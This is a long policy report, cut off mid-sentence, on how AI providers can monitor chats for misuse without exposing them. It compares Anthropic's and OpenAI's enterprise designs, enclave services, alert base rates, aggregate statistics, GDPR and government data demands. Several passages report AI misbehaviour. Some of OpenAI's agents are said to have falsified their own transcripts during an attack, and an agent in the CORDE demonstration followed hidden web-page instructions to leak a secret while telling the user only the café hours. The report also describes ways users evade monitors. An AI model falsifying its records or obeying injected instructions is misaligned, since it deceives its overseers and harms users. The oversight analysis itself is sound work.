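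| | Anthropic's June rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where conversations sit | With Anthropic or the cloud company | In the customer's cloud storage | On infrastructure the customer controls, or (in development) with OpenAI |
| Who holds the keys | Anthropic or the cloud company, unless an eligible customer adds its own | The customer | The customer |
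| What the monitor reads | Prompts and answers from the past 30 days | Prompts and answers from a rolling window of unstated length | Prompts and answers in related conversations, over an unstated period |
| Who receives the full alert | The provider | The customer | The customer |
| What the developer learns | The content of flagged conversations, if it sold the service directly | What the customer reports; whether it also sees the alert is unstated | The alert's category and severity |
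| When the provider's staff may look | After a flag, with a log of each access | Not at all, if the customer chose fully automated review | When the customer shares content, or for suspected child abuse images |

In August, Gogia described the difference between the companies this way: Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the supplier to hold the alert. Anthropic has since changed its position. According to the published descriptions, only OpenAI is now sure to receive at least part of every alert.

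The monitor has to read conversations, so customer-held keys do not hide them from it. In a typical cloud service, a program must send a request to a separate key service to unlock a stored file. The key service checks the request against the customer's rules and records it. The customer can therefore give only the monitor access, see how often it opens files, and revoke that access. But the record shows only that the monitor opened a file. The customer has to trust the provider about what the monitor then did with the text, unless it runs in an enclave that the customer can check by attestation. Neither company's announcement mentions such an enclave.

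The terms of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards also vary by customer. Storage, keys and fully automated review are separate options, so a customer that moves its storage without choosing automated review may still have outsiders reading flagged conversations. Anthropic's announcement says that human review by Anthropic is not "required", whereas Pogorelec reports that neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud company's can review the content. Anthropic's general documentation also still contains the rule that lets it keep flagged conversations for two years, and it is unclear how that rule applies here. A customer that cares about these points should settle them in its contract.

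Anthropic's announcement also gives no minimum time that customers must keep the data. The Stack reports that customers can store it under their own retention policies. If a bank deleted everything overnight, the monitor would have little to compare.

### What has reached customers

Anthropic opened Enterprise Frontier Safeguards to eligible customers as a public beta on November 23. It works with Anthropic's own platform, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, and Microsoft's Foundry is due to follow. On Bedrock, and on the version of the service that Google manages, the cloud company runs the monitor and the data never leaves its systems. Anthropic charges nothing for the safeguards, but customers pay for their storage.

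AWS will end temporary zero data retention for the Covered Models on Bedrock on December 31, 2026. After that, it will keep all traffic for those models for up to 30 days for automated checks. AWS describes customer-held keys and storage as planned features, although Pogorelec lists Bedrock among the platforms where the beta is already available. A bank that depends on either feature should confirm that the feature works on its own account before the end of 2026.

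OpenAI's system is harder to assess. In August the company was testing it with early customers, and Bloomberg reported that these included Microsoft and the data company Databricks. OpenAI planned to begin the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. By early December there was no public sign of either, though it may have briefed customers privately.

Gogia considers the design entirely feasible but hard to verify. A white paper could help by explaining how a monitor reads encrypted conversations that OpenAI's staff cannot open. Tetali, the head of OpenAI's Private Stack team, suggests one possible answer in the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*. The talk proposes using enclaves and attestation to run safety checks without routine human access, and it lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. The abstract does not present this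 as a description of Private Safety Processing.

### A stolen key

Suppose a thief steals the bank's access key and uses the model to plan break-ins at other companies. Both designs suit this case well, because the bank wants to catch the thief. The monitor can detect traffic unlike the bank's usual work. The bank's security team can tell at once whether its own staff sent the requests, which an outside reviewer could not, and can cancel the key.

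Much depends on how quickly the team reacts. If the alert arrives at three in the morning, OpenAI knows its category and severity and could suspend the key itself. Anthropic's real-time classifiers can still block a request that is dangerous on its own, but the company hasn't said whether it would suspend an account because of a Safety Case before the customer replied. A thief who had also broken into the bank's cloud account might delete the Safety Case from storage, so the bank would be safer collecting cases through the programming interface and keeping them in a separate system.

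### A rogue employee

Suppose one of the bank's engineers spends several weeks using two accounts to ask the model how to get into the payroll system. Her employer is in the best position to investigate because it can find out whether she had permission to test the system, compare the transcripts with its door and login records, and interview her.

The bank's control of the evidence becomes a weakness if the engineer helps administer the storage. The bank sets the access rules, manages the keys and decides what to log, so she could read the alerts about herself or delete the transcripts. The bank can reduce this risk by giving control of the storage to people who do not use the model for their own work.

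OpenAI's announcement does not mention any detail in its signal that would identify an individual user. If the signal contains none, OpenAI may have to choose between suspending the bank's whole account and doing nothing. Anthropic hasn't explained how narrowly it could act.

An honest employee may lose some privacy under either of the newer designs. If the monitor wrongly flagged her conversation under the June rule, a stranger at Anthropic or the cloud company would read it and record having done so. Under the newer designs, the reader would be her employer, who decides her pay and promotion and writes the rules for the log. The bank's data is better protected from outsiders, but the people whose words it contains may care more about who inside the bank can read them.

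### A customer that ignores the alert

The hardest case is a customer that is itself the misuser, such as a small security firm that sells break-ins as authorised testing. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards sends the alert to the firm itself, which also holds the transcripts and the keys. The firm can then claim that a client had approved the work, or say nothing.

Anthropic keeps some powers over such a firm. Under the temporary zero-retention offer, Anthropic still applies its usage policy, real-time classifiers and enforcement systems to all traffic, and may withdraw the offer in response to misuse. If the same terms apply to Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic could put the firm back under the 30-day rule or cut it off. But it hasn't published a deadline for answering a Safety Case or a standard for judging the answer. If Anthropic sees neither the alert nor the transcripts, it may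 not know that an answer is needed.

OpenAI receives the category and severity of each alert, so it can act without the customer's help, but this is little information to act on. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 customers are misusers, and that the monitor flags eight of them along with 0.5% of the honest customers. That is about 50 honest customers, or roughly six for every misuser it catches. These numbers are invented, but the same problem arises with any monitor looking for rare misuse, and OpenAI cannot tell a criminal from a legitimate tester by the category "cyberattack".

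An honest firm that OpenAI suspends can appeal by sharing its conversations. Sharing them is the customer's choice, as OpenAI says, but a firm that cannot work until it wins its appeal may not feel free to decline. Anthropic's design lets a firm clear itself without showing anyone the text, which puts less pressure on honest firms but also protects dishonest ones.

A dishonest customer with full control of its storage could also delete or edit conversations before the monitor read them. Some of OpenAI's agents did something similar when they falsified their own transcripts during the Hugging Face attack. The provider could prevent this by taking a fingerprint of each conversation as it passed through, then stopping the service if the stored copy was missing or did not match. Neither company has said whether it does so.

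Screening customers before they join may therefore be the best protection. Anthropic offers the new system only to eligible organisations, and everyone else stays under the 30-day rule. A firm that sells break-ins would presumably find it harder to qualify than Wells Fargo, but Anthropic's announcement doesn't list the criteria.

### Satisfied customers and sceptics

Anthropic's announcement quotes customers including Wells Fargo, which said, "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection", and called this exactly what it had asked for. Anthropic chose which customers to quote, so the praise doesn't show how many others remain dissatisfied. It does show that some of the most heavily regulated companies in the United States will accept automated inspection if they control the data and no outsider reads it.

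These customers also take on more work. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that a regulated firm now has to staff the alert queue itself. In Gogia's view, OpenAI's system likewise moves the burden of investigation without removing it. A large bank has a security team on duty at all hours, but a medical practice with one part-time technician may leave a serious alert unread for a week.

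Privacy critics object to the name. *Anthropic's Zero Data Retention*, a blog post from MindStudio, which sells tools for building AI applications, argues that Anthropic still reads the data even if customers store it. The criticism is partly fair, since automated reading is still inspection and can lead to a customer losing its account. The developers reply that none of their staff see the text, and staff access was many customers' main objection to the June rule.

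Customers who wanted no copy to exist anywhere have a stronger complaint. Under ordinary zero data retention, a bank could choose to keep no record of a conversation after it ended. To use the new safeguards, it has to store its conversations and protect them from thieves and its own staff.

### Child abuse images and consumer accounts

US law requires OpenAI to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so even under zero data retention it keeps images that its systems flag as possible examples and has people review them. No business customer can negotiate away this one exception, and Private Safety Processing will not change it. The exception is narrow, and the harm is grave enough to justify overriding the customer's refusal. But a hospital that sends clinical photographs of children to the model should know that a reviewer at OpenAI could see one if it is flagged by mistake. Anthropic's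 terms also let it keep data where the law requires, whatever the customer has agreed, and AWS has its own measures against child sexual abuse material on Bedrock.

Consumers have no comparable way to refuse. Private Safety Processing does not cover ChatGPT's Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, and zero data retention never did. Anthropic kept conversations from its Free, Pro, Max and Ultra plans before June, so the new rule changed little for those users. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is for organisations. The protections a bank has negotiated therefore do not cover a client's letter that an employee pastes into a personal account.

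## Monitoring services whose operators cannot read users' conversations

Consumers cannot negotiate retention terms as banks can, but they can sometimes choose a service whose operator cannot read their chats. Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024, and Google and WhatsApp have since built similar systems. In each one, the model runs in an enclave, and the user's phone sends nothing until it has verified that the enclave is running approved software. This stops curious engineers from reading chats, but it also stops anyone from checking them for signs that a user is planning an attack.

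### What Apple, Google and WhatsApp document

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the service that handles iPhone requests too demanding for the phone itself. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a similar service for Pixel phones. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, updated October 2026) explains how WhatsApp summarises unread messages and suggests replies. Since May 2026, Meta has also used that system for Incognito Chat, a private conversation with its assistant. According to Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI*, nobody at the company can read these chats, and Meta does not save them.

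| | Apple | Google | WhatsApp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse checks | Apple allows the service to use a request only to answer it, which rules out reporting misuse | Safety modules inside enclaves filter the answers | Classifiers may screen requests, but Meta cannot see their results |
| Logs that leave the enclave | Only entries and metrics that Apple specified and audited in advance | Nothing by default; anonymous statistics for products that need them | Only log lines on an approved list, plus numerical counters |
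| What outsiders can check | The software itself, a public log of its fingerprints, and some source code | A public list of software fingerprints, and reports by invited auditors | A fingerprint log run by Cloudflare, and reports that users can export |

Neither Google nor Meta describes a check that alerts its staff. Meta hides the amount of traffic between its coordinating program and any classifier, because a change in that traffic could reveal that a chat had triggered the classifier. Meta therefore probably cannot count the dangerous requests that its filters stop.

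Users must trust the three companies to different degrees. Apple's devices send data only to software whose fingerprint appears in a public log, and Apple promises to publish the software within 90 days. Google's phones rely on Google's own checks. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), a review by the security firm NCC Group, explains that the phone encrypts data to a key that Google holds. A Google key store uses that key only for servers that another Google system has approved. After 100 person-days, the reviewers concluded that the design protects users well from a rogue employee, but that Google as an organisation could still extract users' data. They consider this unavoidable because Google also makes the chips. Google has said that later versions will let experts inspect the attestation evidence.

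When Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres in 2026, it tried to avoid depending on any one company. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that at least two independent vendors must vouch for any component that could leak user data. Apple was still phasing in the full protections during that summer's preview.

A public log protects users only if it works and someone reads it. TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* reports that in May 2026 the security firm Secorizon examined 40 sections of the log for WhatsApp's system and found that 30 had never moved past their first entry and 10 had not started. This raises doubts about whether outsiders could have caught Meta if it had tried to read users' chats, though it does not show that Meta could read them. Besides the audit by Trail of Bits, NCC Group (2025) reviewed the code for message summaries, and described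 its review as best-effort and limited in time.

Smaller companies can offer similar protection on standard chips. Tinfoil, the enclave host that Pour Demain used for its white-box test, starts each machine with a small program that enforces a published configuration. According to Gloria Z, the program also collects attestations from the GPUs and adds the results to the report that users check.

### Checks on the user's own phone

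One way to oversee a private service is to run the check on the user's phone, before anything leaves it. Meta is testing this in Scam Alert, an optional WhatsApp feature that covers messages between people. A user who switches it on downloads a small model that examines messages from people outside her contacts. If a message looks like a scam, she sees a warning, which the sender cannot see, and can block the sender, report the message or carry on. Meta receives the message only if she reports it.

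The user consents to a search of her phone for her own benefit, and she can turn the search off at any time. Meta publishes the model's weights and records every version in a public ledger before any phone can download it, so Meta cannot secretly send one person a model that searches for something else.

A check that runs on the user's phone works for scams because the user is the likely victim. If someone asks an AI to help him break into a company, the check would have to run on his own phone, and he would leave it off. He could also download the published weights and test different wordings until one passed. A compulsory check would stop careless attackers but not one who altered the app, and it would also search everyone else's phone.

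### A monitor inside the enclave

An attacker cannot switch off a monitor that runs in the same enclave as the model. Gloria Z proposes passing every request through safety classifiers and sending flagged material to a second private system that decides what to do. Attestation would let users and auditors confirm that the monitor is present without seeing any chats.

The user accepts this monitor as part of the service, and can refuse it only by using a different service. She cannot learn from the software's fingerprint what the monitor looks for, so the operator has to explain that in plain language. Publishing the monitor's full code would let attackers practise against it. An independent auditor could instead examine the secret parts and publish a description with the matching fingerprint, though users would then have to trust the auditor.

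Such a monitor still misses two kinds of misuse. The first is an attack spread over several conversations, because Apple and WhatsApp delete each request after answering it. The enclave could instead keep an encrypted history that only approved software can open. Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, built a system called CORDE that does this. But an operator that adopted it could no longer promise users that it keeps none of their data.

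The second limitation is that a user who is refused can reword the request and try again. All three services send requests through an outside relay that hides the phone's internet address, and they accept anonymous tokens that prove a device is genuine without identifying its owner. The monitor can therefore refuse to answer, but it has no account to suspend.

### Why most alerts would be false

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a service handles 10 million chats a day, of which 100 are seriously harmful. Its monitor catches 95% of the harmful chats and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. Each day it would flag 95 harmful chats and about 10,000 others. Only about 0.9% of its alerts would be correct, and it would still miss five harmful chats.

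| Invented monitor | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 0.001% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| The first monitor, then a second check that keeps 90% of true alerts and 1% of false ones | 86 | 100 | 46% |

Harmful chats are so rare (one in 100,000) that almost all alerts from the monitor in the first row would be false, even though it flags only one in 1,000 innocent chats. If a person spent five minutes on each alert, the service would need about 105 full-time reviewers, who would spend almost all their time reading innocent people's conversations. A user who had one innocent chat a day would have a 31% chance of at least one false alert within a year (1 − 0.999<sup>365</sup>).

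A second check helps a great deal, as the third row shows, and it can run inside the enclave. But that row assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes. Two similar models may both misread a novelist's murder scene or a nurse's question about overdoses. People whose work involves dangerous subjects would then repeatedly trigger false alerts.

How a service should respond to an alert depends on how much harm a mistake would do. It can refuse to answer on weak evidence, because the novelist loses little and can rephrase her question. Suspending her account or letting a stranger read her chat requires much better evidence than the first monitor provides.

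### Who may open an alert

Under the newer arrangements for businesses, the customer's own security team investigates alerts. A consumer has no such team, and the person an alert is about may be the one causing the harm.

The operator can avoid the problem by not letting anyone open alerts and having the model refuse dangerous requests. Incognito Chat works this way, according to eWeek's *WhatsApp’s Incognito Chat Makes Meta AI Conversations Private*. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, thinks people's questions to an AI should stay private but worries that nobody will be accountable for its answers. If the model wrongly helps someone, the operator may never find out.

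The enclave could also release a short signal, as OpenAI plans to do for its business customers. For a consumer service, a signal containing only "cyberattack, severe" would be of little use without the user's name, and adding the name would remove the anonymity these services promise.

A third approach is to let human reviewers read only the worst cases. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, Altman (2025) wrote that OpenAI was developing ways to protect users' conversations even from its own employees. Automated systems would still look for serious misuse, and the company might pass the most critical risks, such as threats to someone's life, to human reviewers. This promise is weaker than Meta's, and a company that wants such an exception should announce it before people start confiding in the service.

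CORDE could make these exceptions harder to abuse. By default, nothing derived from a user's chat leaves the enclave. Before the software releases anything, it must record the exact text, the recipient and the reason in a log that the user can read, and receive confirmation of the entry. The log runs in its own enclave, and the user can verify that the service writes to that same log. In a test with an AI agent that often contacted outside services, recording each disclosure added 0.44% to task time.

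If the hardware is secure and someone has checked the code, the log prevents the operator from hiding an unjustified disclosure, though it cannot stop one. The log can also hinder investigations, because it shows a suspect that someone has read his chat. The operator could delay the suspect's access to the entry and show it to an independent body in the meantime, but this would weaken the guarantee for everyone.

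Automatic refusal seems the best response to most alerts. A person should read a chat only when a second check confirms a threat to someone's life, and the user should eventually be able to see that someone read it.

### Statistics about groups of users

Many questions about a service don't require anyone to open a chat. A regulator may want to know whether more people are asking for medical advice, or how often the model refuses. Clio, a system that Anthropic built to study how people use Claude, is an early example. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes how it works:

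1. A language model summarises each chat, for example by stating what the user asked for, and leaves out personal details.
2. Another model converts the summaries into numbers so that the system can group similar chats.
3. The system deletes groups with too few chats (fewer than 50, for example) or too few users.
4. A third model describes each remaining group.
5. A fourth scores each description for privacy from 1 to 5, where 1 means that it contains details such as names.

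Summaries of groups of conversations can replace reading individual ones for some purposes. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025) used Clio to match millions of conversations to tasks in different occupations. For many questions, such as which occupations use AI most, analysing large groups of conversations gave much the same results as analysing each one.

Clio was built for chats that Anthropic holds, so users' privacy depends on the company following its own procedure. WhatsApp's Scam Alert uses a stricter method. Phones send counts of warnings to an enclave, which combines them and releases only totals that include enough people. If the privacy settings are weaker than the limits built into the app, the phone does not send its counts. Users can also prevent this by leaving the feature off, whereas Clio's method does not require anyone to ask them.

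A minimum group size hides people with unusual conversations, but it also hides rare misuse. Suppose the 100 daily harmful chats in the earlier example fall into five types, with 20 of each. A daily report with a minimum of 50 would show none of them. A weekly report would have 140 of each type and could show all five if the system grouped them correctly, though it would not show who was responsible.

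The summaries can also leak information. *CLIOPATRA* describes an attack in which someone inserts invented chats that get past Clio's protections and extract information from a real user's chat. Requiring at least 50 chats for each summary offers little protection if the attacker wrote all but one of them.

Newer systems use differential privacy, which adds random noise to limit how much one contribution can affect the published result. A number called ε (epsilon) sets the limit. In the basic form, adding or removing one contribution changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e<sup>ε</sup>, or about 2.7 when ε is 1. *Urania* (2025) applies this method to AI chats. It adds noise when grouping the chats, releases noisy keyword counts, and has a language model write each summary from the keywords alone.

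It matters whether a contribution means one chat or one person. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) points out that someone with several conversations can affect several of the published statistics. If the guarantee covers single chats with ε at 1, the limit for a person with ten chats is e<sup>10</sup>, or about 22,000, which is too high to give much protection. An inspector who relies on such statistics should ask for a guarantee that covers each person.

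### When the user chooses to show a chat

A user can also share her own chat with an inspector. WhatsApp, for example, lets users export a report of their requests, the answers, and the attestation details of the enclaves that handled them. Her consent to share is much more meaningful than her acceptance of a service's terms, because she can see exactly what she is sharing and can decline.

A user who wants to report a harmful answer needs to have kept the evidence. WhatsApp's reports are off by default and omit messages that are no longer available, and Incognito chats disappear unless the user changes the setting. A woman who followed bad medical advice from the assistant might therefore have nothing to show a regulator. Services could reduce this problem by offering to save a signed copy on the user's phone whenever she marks an answer as harmful.

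A user who reports an incident may not have to reveal the whole chat. In a demonstration of CORDE, a user told an AI agent a secret and later asked it for a café's opening hours. The agent followed hidden instructions on the café's web page and sent the secret to an outside address, but told the user only the opening hours. The log showed what the agent had sent, so the user could report the incident to the provider without repeating the secret. A second agent then read the saved messages inside the enclave, traced the leak to the web page, and sent the provider a report that left the secret out.

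Like other inspection by consent, disclosure of conversations by users is a good way to find faults that harm them, but it will almost never uncover deliberate misuse.

### When European law requires consent

The GDPR applies to automated monitoring even if no human reads the result. An operator isn't exempt just because it has made itself unable to read the chats. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about Facebook pages, that an organisation can share responsibility for processing personal data it has no access to.

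Consent is only one of the six legal grounds in Article 6 of the GDPR. A company that monitors chats for serious misuse would more naturally rely on its "legitimate interests". It must then show that its aim is lawful, that the monitoring is necessary for that aim, and that users' interests and rights do not outweigh it. Monitoring is more likely to pass this test if an enclave-based monitor reads the chats and reports only rare, serious cases than if staff browse transcripts. Users may object under Article 21, but the company can continue if it has compelling grounds. If a law requires the monitoring, legal obligation is a separate ground.

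Sensitive data is a harder problem. Article 9 prohibits processing information about health, religion, political opinions or sex life unless a further exception applies, such as explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. A monitor that reads every chat will inevitably read about illnesses and affairs, so legitimate interests alone may not be enough. A company that wants to monitor everyone without asking would be safest if a specific law authorized the monitoring.

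Consent is a poor basis for compulsory monitoring. The GDPR requires consent to be freely given and as easy to withdraw as to give. Attackers will withdraw theirs if that switches off the monitor. If monitoring continues after a user withdraws, the company never really asked for consent, and it would do better to tell users plainly that monitoring is a condition of the service.

Under a separate law, the ePrivacy Directive, a company generally needs consent to read information stored on a user's device, such as a phone, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the user has requested. Scam Alert's opt-in design fits this rule, but a hidden scanner would not. The directive also protects messages between people, so monitoring them normally requires the users' consent or a law that permits it. It is less clear whether this protection extends to a person's chat with an AI, since only one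 party is a person.

The GDPR does not cover anonymous statistics, but it does cover producing them from people's chats, so the operator needs a legal basis for that step. Published summaries are not anonymous if an attacker can recover one person's details from them.

### What users know and accept

Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people about using general-purpose chatbots for mental health. Some wrongly believed that the law protected these conversations in the same way as sessions with a licensed therapist. The study is too small to show how common this mistake is, but because some users make it, a company should not treat a user's openness as agreement to monitoring.

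In a representative survey of Germans, Geierhaas, Otto and colleagues (2023) found that most would accept scanning on their own devices to combat child abuse or terrorism. Support fell sharply for less serious offences, and only 20% of the supporters said they had no concerns about abuse of the system. This suggests that the public cares about keeping the list of targeted harms narrow and preventing the operator from adding to it.

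Tran and colleagues' finding that anonymity made sharing more acceptable gives some support to aggregate statistics. But none of these studies asked people about a monitor inside an enclave. Researchers could study this cheaply by describing the same chat service to several groups, changing only who can open an alert, and asking whether people would use it. They should also check that participants understood the description, because someone who takes "nobody can read your chats" to mean that no software checks them has not agreed to the monitor.

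## Answering government demands for users' conversations

A court may be able to obtain a user's chats even if she believes that no company can read them, depending on what the company stores and what kind of order it receives. Police can get a warrant for the chats, and a court can order the company to save or disclose them for a civil lawsuit. Some governments can also order a company to build or keep the ability to decrypt its users' data.

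| Order | Does the user find out? | Who can object? | What can a company with no readable copy hand over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warrant for one person's chats | Often not at first; US police with a warrant need not tell her, and a court can forbid the company to | The company; the user usually only later, if prosecutors use the chats against her | Account and payment details, and perhaps encrypted text that it cannot open |
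| Civil order to save or disclose chats | Only if the company, the court or the press makes it public | The company, as a party to the lawsuit | The same, but nothing it has already deleted |
| Order to build or keep the ability to decrypt | Not officially, if the order is secret | The company, partly behind closed doors | Nothing yet; the order requires it to become able to answer later warrants |

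### Warrants for chat records

The first known US federal warrant for ChatGPT records became public in October 2025. Investigators at the Department of Homeland Security wanted to identify the administrator of several dark-web sites that hosted child abuse material. According to heise online's *Precedent*, the suspect told them he used ChatGPT and shared some of his prompts, including one about Sherlock Holmes meeting a character from Star Trek. The prompts were unrelated to the crime but could help OpenAI find his account. The warrant demanded his other conversations, name, address and payment data. Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, reports that the government has since arrested a suspect and cautions that earlier warrants may still be under seal.

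The FBI later used a warrant to get a known suspect's prompts to Grok, xAI's chatbot. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that a US law, the Stored Communications Act, requires a warrant for both prompts and answers, because courts have long treated what people type into websites as the contents of a communication. The Homeland Security agent cited the same law in his application, though he may have copied the wording from a template. OpenAI (2025) says in its law enforcement policy that it discloses content only in response to a warrant or its equivalent, but will disclose other account data in response to a subpoena. xAI's policy is vaguer and lists a subpoena among the acceptable documents.

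Police could also look for suspects by asking a company for everyone who typed a certain question, which Pfefferkorn calls a reverse prompt warrant. Google's experience suggests how quickly such requests could spread. After it began to answer geofence warrants, which police use to find out whose phones were near a certain place at a certain time, they grew to more than a quarter of all the warrants it received in the United States. Google eventually changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer comply.

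On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 in *Chatrie v. United States* that police conduct a Fourth Amendment search when they get a person's phone location from Google. The amendment bans unreasonable searches, but Stevens & Lee's *Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy* explains that the court left open whether this search was reasonable. Earlier that year, the law firm Perkins Coie had called it an open question whether the Fourth Amendment protects AI chats. *Chatrie* makes it harder to argue that people lose this protection simply because a company stores their chats, but lower courts may decide that the ruling covers only location data.

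Innocent people caught by a reverse warrant can seldom object because they don't know about it, so they depend on the company to object for them. Bloomberg Law's *Google's Secret Warrant Fight Over DOJ Pipe Bomb Probe Revealed* (2026) describes a 2023 warrant for the identities of hundreds of people who had searched for the headquarters of the two main US political parties before someone planted pipe bombs there. Google fought the warrant in secret as "grossly overbroad", and the public learned of this only in June 2026.

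### The New York Times case

A court order in a civil case can cover millions of people who aren't suspected of anything. The New York Times is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wants to know whether ChatGPT reproduces its articles. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that it would otherwise have deleted. VentureBeat reports that these included temporary chats and chats users had deleted, and that OpenAI did not tell users until June 5. OpenAI fought the order and later resumed letting users delete their chats.

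The dispute then moved to disclosure. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, the newspaper first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. Wang ordered OpenAI to produce a random sample of 20 million from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI offered to search for conversations that involved the plaintiffs and produce only those. Wang rejected this, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on January 5, 2026. OpenAI complied after removing identifying details, and it limits what the newspaper's side can copy or print. In March, Wang ordered it to produce another 88 million logs of ChatGPT's output, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The copyright case was still going on in the autumn.

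OpenAI's proposed search would have exposed fewer people, but the newspaper would have had to trust OpenAI to run it properly. A random sample can also show how often ChatGPT reproduces articles, unlike a set of hand-picked matches. An enclave might have served both sides by counting the matching passages and releasing only the totals.

The sample of 20 million conversations left out OpenAI's business, education and API customers, so consumers again had less protection than companies. OpenAI says that Anthropic agreed to produce five million of its own users' conversations in a separate lawsuit.

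An enclave service that deletes each chat after answering would have no past chats to hand over. To preserve future chats, its operator would have to change the software, and users' devices might detect the change. A court order to do this would require redesigning the service, which goes well beyond an ordinary order to stop deleting files.

### Whether AI chats are privileged

Altman has called for an "AI privilege" that would protect people's chats as the law protects conversations with a lawyer. US courts have not created one. In *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner* (Rakoff, 2026), a federal judge in New York considered 31 documents recording the defendant's conversations with Claude. Heppner, an executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million, had used Claude to work out his defence after learning he was under investigation. He later gave the results to his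 lawyers.

Judge Rakoff ruled on February 10 that prosecutors could read Heppner's chats with Claude. He reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer and that the chats were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to collect them, train on them and disclose them to authorities. Heppner's lawyers had also not told him to use Claude. Rakoff said that if they had, Claude might arguably have counted as their agent. US law separately protects material that lawyers or their agents prepare for a case, but Rakoff held that this protection did not apply to documents Heppner had prepared on his own.

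On the same day, a federal court in Michigan reached the opposite result in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, according to AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner*. In that case, a woman representing herself had used ChatGPT. The two decisions may be compatible, since someone without a lawyer has to prepare her own case. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) notes that *Heppner* left several questions open, including whether a private AI tool or a different privacy policy would change the result.

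A service whose operator cannot read chats would weaken Rakoff's point about confidentiality, but Claude would still not be a lawyer. Police can also often get a conversation from the user when they can't get it from the company. Such a service would not have kept these documents from the FBI, which found them when it searched Heppner's home.

### The UK's orders to Apple

A company that has no key cannot decrypt a user's data for the police, but the UK government can order the company to change its service. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets the Home Secretary issue a technical capability notice, which requires a company to be able to supply data when it later receives a warrant. The company may not reveal the notice without permission.

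The dispute with Apple concerns Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that keeps the encryption keys for a user's iCloud backups on the user's devices, where Apple cannot access them. Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge* and the tribunal's judgment by Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026) cover most of the dispute's history.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | The UK gives Apple a notice that reportedly covers iCloud users worldwide |
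| February 2025 | The Washington Post reveals the notice, and Apple withdraws the feature from the UK |
| April 7, 2025 | The Investigatory Powers Tribunal refuses to keep Apple's legal challenge secret |
| August 2025 | The US Director of National Intelligence says that the UK has agreed to drop its demand |
| October 2025 | The press reports that a new notice, aimed at British users, has replaced the first; the tribunal dismisses Apple's challenge because circumstances have changed |
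| July 2026 | Apple brings a second challenge |
| November 19, 2026 | The tribunal confirms that the government has given Apple a notice |
| First half of 2027 | The tribunal expects to hear the main arguments |

The November ruling does not decide whether the notice is lawful. The government had argued that even confirming the notice's existence would damage national security, but the judges thought adversaries would learn nothing new from the confirmation, according to *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026). A government spokesperson then said that the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain its ability to help the police.

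The procedure makes it hard for anyone except the company to object. Privacy International and the campaign group Liberty could bring their own case only because of the leak, and the tribunal refused WhatsApp's request to take part. The tribunal held part of the September hearing without the campaigners and another part without Apple as well. A lawyer appointed to assist the tribunal argued on behalf of those excluded.

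No AI company is publicly known to have received a similar notice, but one could have, since the notices are secret. An operator would find it hard to comply secretly if its users' devices accepted only software listed in a public log. It could instead withdraw the protected service from the country, as Apple did, and users would then at least know that they had lost that protection.

### The EU's slower approach

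In June 2025, the European Commission (2025) published a plan for police access to data and promised a "Technology Roadmap" on encryption in 2026. Experts in policing, cybersecurity and fundamental rights are to look for ways to decrypt data lawfully without weakening security. Inside Privacy reports that the Commission gave no sign of proposing a law to break encryption, and that the roadmap was due by mid-2026. The roadmap does not appear to have been published by early December.

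A separate EU negotiation concerns scanning messages for child abuse material. Since July 2026, a temporary exemption from EU privacy rules has let companies scan messages that lack end-to-end encryption, which only the sender and recipient can undo. The Council's presidency now wants to make the exemption permanent. By December 1, 594 scientists from 34 countries had signed an open letter against this, *Concerns of scientists and researchers Regarding the Proposed Detection Measures* (2026). They complain that the proposal doesn't make clear whether scanning could extend to encrypted services, and they want courts to restrict it to identified suspects. The proposal concerns messages between people, and it is uncertain how far such rules would apply to a person's chat with an AI.

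### The long argument over exceptional access

Security researchers use the term "exceptional access" for a way to read encrypted data that designers build into a system for the authorities. In the 1990s, the US government proposed the Clipper Chip, an encryption device with a government master key, but dropped the plan after opposition from industry and abroad. When British and American leaders revived the idea, 15 specialists responded with *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015).

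Their main target was key escrow. Software normally locks each message with its own key, then locks that key so that only the recipient can open it. Under escrow, it also makes a second locked copy of the key for an agent who can open it for the police. The specialists' objections are as follows:

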